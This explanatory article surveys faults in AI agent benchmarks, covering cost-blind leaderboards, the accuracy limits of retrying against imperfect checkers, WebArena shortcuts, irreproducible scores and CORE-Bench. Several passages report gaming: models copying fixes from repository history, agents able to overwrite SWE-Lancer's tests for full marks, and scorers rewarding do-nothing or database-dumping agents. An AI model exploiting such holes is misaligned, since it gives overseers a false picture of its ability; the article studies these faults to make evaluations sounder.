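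Switching benchmarks can also change which agent is ahead. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the repositories' history. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. DeepSWE also has weak tests. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of several agent benchmarks, examined 106 DeepSWE tasks. In 36 of them, the human-written fix still received full marks with one block of changes missing.

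The SWE-bench website still uses Verified for its default leaderboard, and its news list includes the 2024 collaboration with OpenAI but not the withdrawal. The SWE-bench team's newer benchmarks, CodeClash and ProgramBench, avoid some of the faults because neither relies on tests written for one particular repair.

In 2024 OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for every task they had examined, but Ganhotra points out that it did not release the task-by-task results of either 2026 audit. With those results, anyone could score a model on the sound tasks alone, without working out minimums from percentages. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail of known faults, leaked-solution checks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

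Companies have moved partly towards private benchmarks. Private tasks are harder to leak, but outsiders cannot check them for the faults found in Verified and Pro. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE but did not describe the tasks or give any other company's result.

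## The HumanEval re-test: why accuracy must be reported with cost

Even if a benchmark's tests are flawless, a developer can raise an agent's score by spending more, because an agent that makes several attempts will sometimes succeed where a single attempt would have failed. In early 2024 the leaderboards for coding agents did not show how much each agent cost to run. That April, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan published *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, which reported what they learned from spending $2,000 to re-run the leading agents. The experiment became the first part of *AI Agents That Matter*.

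### Three agents against three simple baselines

The team chose three agents whose developers claimed top scores on the 164 short exercises of HumanEval. All three run their code on the example tests in the problem description. If it fails, LDB has a model debug it, LATS searches through alternative versions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. Narasimhan and Yao, from Princeton's other group, are among Reflexion's co-authors, and Narasimhan commented on a draft of the re-test.

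The team compared these agents with three baselines that do no debugging or reflection. "Retry" prompts GPT-4 for a solution up to five times and stops when one passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4. None of the baselines had access to the tests that decided the final score.

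The team ran each system five times. These are the averages, and the costs cover all 164 problems:

| System | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9 | $0.05 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 only | 80.2 | $0.63 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0 | $134.50 |
| LDB, Reflexion's code debugged by GPT-3.5 | 88.9 | $4.19 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
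| LDB, GPT-4's code debugged by GPT-3.5 | 91.0 | $2.19 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| LDB, GPT-4 only | 93.3 | $6.36 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. Its best run scored 91.5%, below warming's worst of 92.1%. LATS and Reflexion both averaged slightly less than GPT-4 did in a single attempt without an agent. The most accurate version of LDB beat warming by a tenth of a point, which is less than one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much.

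When Kapoor and colleagues wrote that LDB cost over 50% more than warming, they were referring to the version that LDB's developers had reported as their best. When GPT-4 wrote the code and GPT-3.5 debugged it, LDB cost slightly less than warming and was about two points less accurate.

The results also raise doubts about where the agents' accuracy came from. LDB's developers had reported that debugging raised GPT-4's score from 75.0% to 89.6%. In the re-test by Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 89.6% without debugging, and adding it raised the score by only 1.4 points. Debugging raised GPT-3.5's score by about six points, but the re-test has no retry baseline for that model, so plain retrying might have done as well.

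The 2025 journal version has the same figures as the 2024 preprint but a more cautious conclusion. In the preprint, Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "lack of evidence" that planning, reflection and debugging explained the gains. They changed this to a "lack of clarity" in the journal version and added a counterexample, in which OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, did better than GPT-4o with retrying and reflection, even after accounting for the computing power each used.

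The team also repeated the test with OpenAI's models from June 2023, in case the newer models' training data included the problems. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, and LATS scored 83.5% for $360.

### Why retrying raises a score

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 60% of its attempts, and a test reliably shows whether it has succeeded. An agent that may try five times fails only if all five attempts fail, so its chance of success is

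$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$$

Because the agent stops at the first success, it needs only 1.65 attempts on average. Retrying raises its accuracy from 60% to 99% and its cost by 65%, without improving the model.

Most of this gain depends on the test. Without one, the agent could still ask five times and take a majority vote. On a yes-or-no question, that would only raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, at five times the cost.

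On HumanEval, retrying added 2.4 points and warming added 3.6. The calculation above assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But real attempts resemble each other, especially at a temperature of zero, and a model tends to solve some problems almost every time and others almost never.

On harder problems, accuracy can keep rising over many more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that ignores cost therefore rewards whoever can pay for the most attempts. For this reason, the team argues that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about which designs are new and useful.

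### The Pareto frontier

The team compares agents by plotting their accuracy against their cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, beats it on both.

Mixtures count because anyone can make one by sending some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. If agent $A$ has accuracy $a_A$ and cost $c_A$, and a user sends it a random share $q$ of the tasks, the mixture has

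$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_A + (1-q)\,a_B, \qquad \text{cost} = q\,c_A + (1-q)\,c_B$$

If one agent scores 60% for $1 per task and another scores 80% for $5, using each on a random half of the tasks will give an average score of 70% for $3 per task. A third agent that scores 67% for $3 is therefore off the frontier, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate. On the chart, the possible mixtures of two agents form the straight line between their points. The frontier is the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.

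No system in the table is both cheaper and more accurate than a single GPT-4 attempt. But sending about three quarters of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same $1.93 and score about 91.2%, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%. Going by the averages, only four systems are on the frontier: GPT-3.5, escalation, warming and LDB with GPT-4. LDB is there because it scores a tenth of a point higher than warming, a difference well within the variation between runs.

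### Optimizing for accuracy and cost together

Once developers measure cost, they can design agents to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions previously used to test ReAct. In this version, an agent succeeded if it found all the right passages.

The team started with DSPy, a tool that automatically chooses worked examples to put in an agent's prompt. The examples improve accuracy, but the model has to process them again for every question, and DSPy used up to eight per prompt without accounting for the cost. The team added a program that tried different numbers and choices of examples, temperatures and formatting instructions to find prompts that were both accurate and short. They used 100 questions for the search and 200 others for the test.

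| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Cost per 100 questions | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DSPy's simpler method | 47.0 | $0.384 | $0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy's random search | 49.5 | $0.376 | $2.70 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimization | 50.9 | $0.174 | $2.71 |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy's simpler method | 62.2 | $0.661 | $0.03 |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy's random search | 61.7 | $0.643 | $4.82 |
| Llama-3-70B, joint optimization | 60.1 | $0.374 | $3.84 |

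Joint optimization cut the running cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B. The team describes accuracy as unchanged, but Llama's accuracy fell by about two points, and a 200-question test is too small to show whether that drop is real. Compared with DSPy's simpler method, the search pays for itself after roughly 1,300 questions, which a busy product might handle in an hour.

### Evaluating a model and choosing a product

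Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two uses of benchmarks. In model evaluation, researchers want to know which changes to a model's design or training data improved it. Dollar prices are a poor measure for this purpose because they change over time and favor large companies with low costs. It makes more sense to compare models that took similar amounts of computing power to train.

Downstream evaluation is for people choosing a model or agent for a product, and they need to know the price. Substitutes for price can mislead them. The French company Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart that used active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, as a stand-in for cost. The chart made Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

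A benchmark that suits researchers can also mislead buyers about cost. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels. To save money, it gives the model each novel once, with all the questions about it. Kapoor and colleagues ran GPT-4 this way and compared it with a retrieval system, which gave GPT-4 only the ten passages that seemed most relevant to each question. Both methods answered about 68% of the questions correctly. The retrieval system cost $52.80 and the full-text method $99.80, so retrieval appeared to cost about half as much.

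But readers usually ask one question at a time. The team calculated that a single question about a new novel costs about 5 cents with retrieval and $1.12 with the full text, or 22 times as much. Product developers often use research benchmarks as buying guides, though this benchmark's makers had not offered it as one.

### The limit on retrying with an imperfect checker

The retry baselines work because HumanEval supplies example tests, but tests can accept wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studies what happens when an agent retries until its answer passes such a test.

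Take a single task. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and $f$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and assume that it always accepts a correct one. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. The checker accepts a correct answer with probability $p$, accepts a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$, or rejects the answer, in which case the agent starts again from the same position. If $A$ is the chance that the final answer is correct when the agent can retry forever, then

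$$A = p + (1-p)(1-f)\,A$$

and solving for $A$ gives

$$A = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With a perfect checker, $f$ is zero and $A$ is 1, so enough attempts will solve any task that the model can solve at all. With an imperfect checker, accuracy has a limit that more spending cannot raise, because an accepted answer is no more likely to be right on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated these numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on HumanEval. They classed 58% of the problems as easy for it, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The example tests accepted a quarter of the wrong answers. Under the formula, unlimited retrying gets 96% of the easy problems right but only 37% of the hard ones. Overall accuracy rises from 56% with one attempt to a limit of 72%, so retrying could never bring this model level with one that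 solves 80% in a single attempt.

To test this on real answers, the team used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of simple programming exercises with many extra tests. The original tests served as the checker, and the extra tests showed whether an accepted answer was correct. Weaker models' accepted answers were wrong more often. For several models, accepted answers were right less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. In one accepted answer, a model that had to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the mistake.

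If wrong answers do harm, the best number of attempts is often small, even when computing power is free. In the Llama example, one rejection lowers the chance that the problem is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. On the hard problems, the checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones. The agent should therefore give up after two attempts if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. When the team counted a wrong answer as four times as harmful as a right one was beneficial, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. At ten times, the best limit was zero for nearly every model in the team's calculations.

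The same problem had already appeared with escalation in the HumanEval re-test. Escalation could use GPT-4 whenever a cheaper model failed the example tests, but it scored 4.6 points lower than GPT-4 alone because some of the cheaper models' wrong answers passed those tests. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that their results weaken the case *AI Agents That Matter* makes for retrying. All three of them had helped to write that paper.

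The exact limits will not apply in other settings. Most of the effect came from problems that had poor tests, and for some families of models the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with extra attempts. The team also did not study agents that keep improving an answer after it passes. But the formula applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers. Bay and Yearick (2026) also argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that extra sampling can leave a reasoning system with a worse answer.

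### Objections to reporting cost

Prices change quickly, so a cost in dollars soon goes out of date. Kapoor and colleagues recommend also publishing the number of tokens, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. The ratio between the costs of LATS and warming stays about the same even if the price of GPT-4 changes, because GPT-4 accounts for almost all of the cost of both. The ratio for escalation is less stable because escalation uses models from several companies.

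Falling prices have not made cost irrelevant either. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, quotes a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. Models also still differ widely in price. In the September 2026 results for SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 solved three more of the 500 tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost 13 times as much per task.

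A better objection is that HumanEval is too easy to show what complex agents can do. GPT-4 failed only about 17 of the 164 problems, which left little room for improvement, and it had probably seen some of them in training. Kapoor and colleagues conceded both points and suggested SWE-bench as a fairer test. The agent's design mattered a great deal on SWE-bench in 2024, as SWE-agent's lead over a plain shell showed. The re-test therefore shows that a developer who claims an improvement should first compare the agent with a simple one that has the same budget, not that complex agents are useless. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues later measured costs on nine benchmarks, most of them much harder than HumanEval, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026).

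Safety evaluators may have a reason to ignore cost. Someone checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know what a well-funded attacker could get from it, and a score from a small budget could be falsely reassuring. *The Capability Frontier* similarly argues that, for benchmarks in general, a single run of one model understates what a given budget can buy, because the money could also pay for repeated runs or several models. Taking the best of many noisy results overstates it.

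But an evaluator who wants the maximum still has to record the spending, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a larger budget would have raised the score. METR suggests that a single score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but not if the score is still climbing. It gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute, which limited runs in one evaluation to 2.5 million tokens because the models otherwise succeeded too often for the institute to measure their ability. Such a limit helps in comparing models but doesn't show what they can do with more tokens. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety benchmarks should report cost because it shows when a dangerous ability is about to become affordable to many people.

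How much an attacker gains from a bigger budget also depends on how reliably the checker detects success. When an attacker tries to break into a private copy of some software, it is usually clear whether the attempt worked, so the attacker can keep retrying with few false successes. Weak tests limit how much a programmer gains from retrying, but that limit would hardly apply here.

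## The WebArena audit: shortcuts, missing held-out tests and irreproducible results

A developer can also raise a score by tailoring the agent to the test, and reporting the cost does not reveal this. The second half of *AI Agents That Matter* examines this problem, mainly through WebArena. This benchmark has 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including an online shop, the forum Reddit and GitLab, where programmers store code. In one task, the agent must post a question to a suitable part of the forum.

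### How STeP led the leaderboard

In mid-2024 an agent called STeP led WebArena with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent and more than double the best score in WebArena's own paper. Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) built it in *SteP* to test a way of dividing up work. A single prompt that covers every kind of web task gets long, and the model makes more mistakes with it. So they wrote 14 shorter sets of instructions, called policies, and let any policy call any other. For example, to find everything a user has changed on GitLab, a list-searching policy goes through the repositories and calls a second copy of itself to go through the changes in each one.

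Sodhi and colleagues designed the policies by sorting WebArena's own tasks into groups. Some were very specific. Several forum tasks involve opening a user's profile, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the policy for this had the agent add `/user/` and the person's name to the site's address. This shortcut fails if the site changes its address format. An agent may also call policies dozens of times in one task, so small risks add up. If each call works 99% of the time, a task with 30 calls succeeds only 74% of the time.

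Kapoor and colleagues accept that these choices made sense for Sodhi and colleagues, who wanted to combine policies for tasks that a developer knows in advance, as when a company automates the same dozen jobs every day. The STeP paper also has good evidence for this approach. A single prompt that joined the instructions from all the policies, up to 8,000 tokens, solved 23% of the tasks, while STeP solved 33.5% (slightly less than its leaderboard score). Both agents had instructions written for WebArena's tasks, so knowing the tasks does not explain the gap.

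Someone choosing a web agent would instead read the leaderboard as an estimate of how often each agent succeeds on websites in general. WebArena had no unfamiliar sites for checking that estimate. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP would score far lower on such sites, but they did not test this, and a general policy such as searching a list might still work there. STeP's largest gain was on the Reddit copy, where it solved 59% of the tasks, compared with 11% for the earlier agent. Either tuning to that site or a better method that happened to suit it would produce such a jump.

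### Four levels of generality

Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can put knowledge of them directly into the scaffold. In principle, a table of stored answers could score 100% on many of them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore consider tuning a more serious problem for agents than contamination of a model's training data. A held-out set is the remedy, but its contents have to match what the benchmark claims to measure. They distinguish four levels of generality. The last two columns show how many benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, first in the 2024 preprint and then in the larger survey that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2025:

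| Level | What a good score should mean | What to hold out | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | The agent can do one fixed kind of problem, such as grade-school math | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | It can do one job, such as booking flights, even after the website changes | Examples that differ from the public ones | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
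| Domain-general | It can do any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| Fully general | It can work in many fields | Whole fields | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

A benchmark passed if it had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan to create one. Even by this lenient standard, only 5 of the 17 benchmarks passed in 2024 and 8 of the 33 in 2025. Of the 33, 17 had no held-out set and no plan for one.

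WebShop passed because its developers also tested their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites. ALFWorld failed because its held-out games have new rooms but the same six types of household task. This gap is serious because the ReAct agents that Verma and colleagues tested nearly always failed when the type of task changed.

Kapoor and colleagues class SWE-bench as task-specific because it only tests resolving GitHub issues. Its test repositories are separate from those the SWE-bench team used for training, but they are also popular Python projects. SWE-bench therefore counts as one of the three task-specific benchmarks that lacked adequate held-out tests in 2024, and the suggested remedy is to hold out repositories in other languages. Two leading scaffolds failed on the JavaScript tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal, which showed that they had been tuned to Python, though a company that writes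 only Python might find the remedy too strict.

The levels of generality are partly guesswork, because many benchmark papers do not state how general their agents should be. WebArena fails at either plausible level. It would need held-out tests on altered versions of its sites if it is task-specific, and on new sites if it is domain-general. Kapoor and colleagues also gave their own CORE-Bench a failing grade, because its held-out research papers come from the same disciplines as the public ones.

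The Princeton researchers think benchmark makers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, since designing one sound benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent. Designing one still takes a lot of work. To test whether web agents can handle redesigned sites, for instance, the makers would have to collect real changes to websites, build them into the test and keep them secret.

### Five causes of irreproducible results

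Kapoor and colleagues also tried to reproduce the published scores of agents on WebArena and HumanEval, and traced the problems they ran into to five causes.

Agents act on an environment that can change during the test. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post. An agent that does the posting tasks one after another hits the limit and fails tasks that it might have completed in a different order. The limit affected 30 of the 129 forum tasks in STeP's evaluation but only 2 in the evaluation of WebArena's own baseline agent.

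Ordinary scoring bugs are another cause. In one of the tasks that hit the limit, STeP had to ask a Pittsburgh forum where new drivers could practice. It filled in the form, got the message "You cannot post more", and stopped because it could not finish, but the log recorded a success. The posting limit may therefore have lowered STeP's score while scoring errors raised it, and the net effect is unknown. STeP's developers also left out 8 of the 812 tasks, for reasons that Kapoor and colleagues could not determine. Even if STeP would have failed all eight, leaving them out would have raised its score by less than half a point.

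Changes to the task set mattered more on HumanEval, which illustrates another cause, the reuse of tests designed for models to evaluate agents. Three of its 164 problems lack the example tests that an agent needs if it debugs its code against them, though a model answering in one attempt can do without them. Reflexion's developers dropped the three problems, LATS's developers dropped those and a fourth, and LDB's developers wrote the missing tests. One leaderboard still ranked their results together. LATS had reported 94.4%, which is 151 of the remaining 160 problems. If it had failed the other four, its score on the full set would have been 92.1%.

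Benchmarks also come without a working scoring program, or with one that does not fit every agent, so developers write their own, and two agents' scores may not be comparable. For some problems, LATS's evaluation ran only part of the tests, which raised its accuracy by about three points in the re-test. LDB's developers misreported which model wrote the code their agent started from in its best result. They named GPT-3.5, but the file they used came from GPT-4.

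The remaining cause is expense. SWE-agent's limit of $4 per task means that a single run on the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. From the average costs that its developers reported, the actual figure was about $5,500. Few teams can pay that five times, so agent papers rarely include error bars, which show how much a score varies. Kapoor and colleagues could afford five runs on HumanEval:

| System | Reported accuracy (%) | Average of five re-runs | Range |
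|---|---|---|---|
| LDB, Reflexion's code | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 |
| LDB, GPT-4's code | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 |

Three of the four agents had reported scores above the best of their five re-runs, although Reflexion's was only barely higher. LDB's developers reported a score for GPT-4 alone that was far below its worst re-run. Both kinds of error make agents look better than they are. LATS's accuracy also varied by nine points between identical runs, so a single run is weak evidence of a gap of two or three points.

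Kapoor and colleagues blame the lack of common standards more than they blame the developers. They report that members of the STeP, LDB, LATS and Reflexion teams commented on a draft, and that the LDB and LATS teams agreed to correct their papers.

### Agents with human help

Testing agents without people can make them seem less useful than they are. Most agent benchmarks measure unsupervised agents, but real users correct an agent, answer its questions and approve important steps. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment by Narasimhan, Yao and two co-authors in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

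An agent that fails every task alone might still save an expert a lot of time. But success with an expert's help is no evidence that the agent could do the work unsupervised, because the expert supplied part of the ability. Tests with human helpers are also expensive, and their results depend on the helpers' skill.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A year after the preprint, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), including Kapoor, turned lessons like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist has three parts. The first, task validity, means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers reporting, such as whether the benchmark's makers publish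 error estimates and known faults.

Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They then measured the effects of several faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without doing any job |
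| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes every impossible request | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Answers pass if they contain the right text anywhere | 40% for an agent that prints the whole database |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a model judge that accepts empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
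| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed after its release | 28 points too low for one agent |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the scorer checks only that the database has not changed, so an agent that returns an empty answer passes these tasks. That agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by a real agent based on GPT-4o. Testing a do-nothing agent could have revealed this fault, but of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA came with results for any trivial system. Only MLE-bench came with a measure of statistical significance.

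SWE-Lancer's developers put their tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the file names and replace the files without the password. Replacing the tests with a single line that always passes was enough to get full marks.

Zhu and colleagues also used the list to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. CVE-Bench counted this attack as a success if the command `SLEEP` appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. This mistake raised scores by 32.5 points. The agent could also contact a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the website into doing so. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

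The checklist's results depend on how closely the person filling it in examines the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for having solvable tasks and for hiding the answers from the agent. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found tasks it considered almost impossible. The repositories' histories had also originally contained the human-written fixes.

### Repeated runs and private tasks in 2026

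For *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 overhaul of WebArena, researchers reviewed all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and replaced the scorer's loose text matching. They also added 95% confidence intervals and a subset of 137 hard tasks that costs 83% less to run. With the agent they tested, the new scorer wrongly rejected about 11% fewer successes. It can also grade a saved run without the live websites, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, so other researchers can check a result without paying for a new run.

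Older scoring is still in use, and results are still hard to compare. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder set of tasks on the same sites, kept a rule that accepts an answer if the right text appears anywhere in it. *Surfer 2* (2025) used its own corrections to 71 WebArena tasks and had five copies of a model vote on whether answers matched. *Web$hell* (2026) used 789 of the 812 tasks in the Verified version because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia data for the other 23. They reported what they left out and why, which some developers in the 2024 audit had not done.

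Gan, He and colleagues (2026) manually checked the GPT-5.5 runs that the original scorer had marked as failures on a 165-task version of WebArena, and reported the results in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. In each of four setups, the agent had completed 9 to 14 of the tasks marked as failures, and correcting these errors raised its score by 5.5 to 8.5 points. In one pair of runs, the agent seemed to do worse with a limit of 25 steps (26.1%) than with a limit of 15 (29.7%), but the corrected scores were nearly equal, at 34.5% and 35.2%. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, and Zhu and colleagues had found that WebArena's scorer also accepts some failed runs.

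Repeated runs and error estimates are becoming more common, at least among benchmarks whose makers follow the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark for agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results, reports how much results vary between runs but lacks a comparison with human researchers. A separate agent does the scoring on test data that the working agent cannot reach. This prevents cheating during a run, but developers can still tune an agent between runs because the data are public.

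WebArena Verified has the same limitation. Its corrected tasks are public and use the same sites, so a developer could still write policies for them. Steel.dev's *WebArena*, an undated leaderboard, lists a best score of 71.6%, twice STeP's, and about 78% for people. We can't tell from the 812 tasks alone how much of that gain would carry over to other websites. *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, is broader, with 300 tasks on 20 web applications. The best agent its makers tried solved 37.0%. But the benchmark also includes audio and video, and the agents differ, so the gap between the two scores is only weak evidence of tuning to WebArena. Its makers run each task in isolation, so posts made during one task don't count toward another's limit.

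Some benchmarks use private tasks, but mostly alongside public ones. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, SWE-Lancer and BIRD, a database benchmark, had private test sets. SWE-bench Multimodal keeps most of its tests private, and Scale AI has a private version of SWE-bench Pro.

### The case against secret tests

Kapoor and colleagues advise benchmark makers to consider keeping held-out tests secret, but outsiders cannot check secret tests for faults. Zhu and colleagues found the hole in SWE-Lancer because they could read its code, and Kapoor and colleagues caught the false success in Pittsburgh because STeP's developers shared their logs. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing both the tasks and the scoring software, along with measures against contamination. They assessed only open benchmarks, so they left out FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that are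 not public.

A private test may well have as many faults as a public one. OpenAI judged roughly 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, and outsiders cannot check whether the private tasks are better. If a private test rejects good answers, a developer whose agent scores badly cannot show that the test is at fault.

Publishing some of the tasks and all of the scoring software is a reasonable compromise. If the makers produced the public and private tasks in the same way, the fault rate in the public tasks is a fair estimate of the rate in the private ones. But outsiders have to trust that the two sets are alike, which is harder when the company that owns the test also sells the models it scores, as with OpenAI's Expert-SWE.

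## CORE-Bench: reproducing research papers and the effect of the scaffold

The CITP team drew on its criticisms of other people's benchmarks when it built CORE-Bench. The benchmark tests computational reproducibility, which is the ability to get a published paper's results again by running its code and data. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) looked at 28 machine-learning papers from a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published work. The volunteers fully reproduced only 18, even though all 28 came with code and data.

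Old software is a common obstacle to reproducing a paper. A script may depend on a dozen libraries that have changed since its authors wrote it, and they may not have recorded which versions they used.

### 90 papers at three levels of difficulty

Checking one paper can take hours, so the team started from CodeOcean, a website where researchers post ready-to-run code. From 5,090 entries, the team chose 90 papers: 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. The code had to be in Python or R, finish within 45 minutes and give nearly the same results every time.

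The team wrote 181 questions about the output, such as what accuracy a model reached or which line in a chart was highest. Each paper became three tasks with the same questions, which makes 270 tasks:

| Level | What the agent gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The full output of a successful run | Find the answers |
| Medium | The code, instructions and a recipe for a Docker container | Run the code in the container and find the answers |
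| Hard | The code, the data and the authors' README file | Install the right software, work out how to run the code, and find the answers |

Half of the papers are for developing agents and half for testing them, so the hard test has 45 tasks.

In one hard task, the code simulates how something such as an epidemic spreads through a network. The code needs the `network-diffusion` library. An agent based on GPT-4o installed version 0.14.4, and the script crashed because it used a component that only version 0.6 supported. The agent identified an older version as a possible fix and searched the web, but it reached its spending limit before it found the right one.

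To set the correct answers, the team ran each paper's code three times. The grader accepts a number if it falls within the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With three runs, $t$ is about 4.3, so the interval extends almost five standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the runs gave accuracies of 81%, 82% and 83%, the grader would accept anything from 77% to 87%. If all three runs gave the same number, $s$ would be zero and the grader would accept only that number. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so the grader usually requires an exact match. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

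### The 2024 results

The team tested AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that the team adapted to the benchmark. CORE-Agent checks that the answer file has the right format, and its prompt includes hints, such as to list the required libraries before running anything. All figures are percentages of the test tasks:

| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
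|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4 | 32.6 | 16.3 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6 | 37.8 | 6.7 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A few days of work on the scaffold tripled GPT-4o's score on the hard level. The team argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* that this effort hardly matters economically, because experts spend millions of hours a year on computational reproducibility.

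Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task helped less, increasing GPT-4o's score on the hard development tasks from 26% to 31%. Successful runs cost $0.54 on average and failed runs cost $2.59, because agents that got stuck usually didn't recover.

### From 42% to 95.5% with the same model

By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on the hard level, 51.1%, using CORE-Agent, which the team had rebuilt on a different software library. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42.2% in the same scaffold, and a higher reasoning setting did not change that. A reader of the leaderboard would have concluded that the newer model was no better at reproducing papers.

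About a week later Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, sent the team a scaffold built on Claude Code, in which Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists four models in both scaffolds. These are the best CORE-Agent scores for each model, with the total cost of the 45 tasks:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Cost | Claude Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | $169 | 77.8% | $87 |
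| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | $92 | 62.2% | $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | $100 | 46.7% | $66 |
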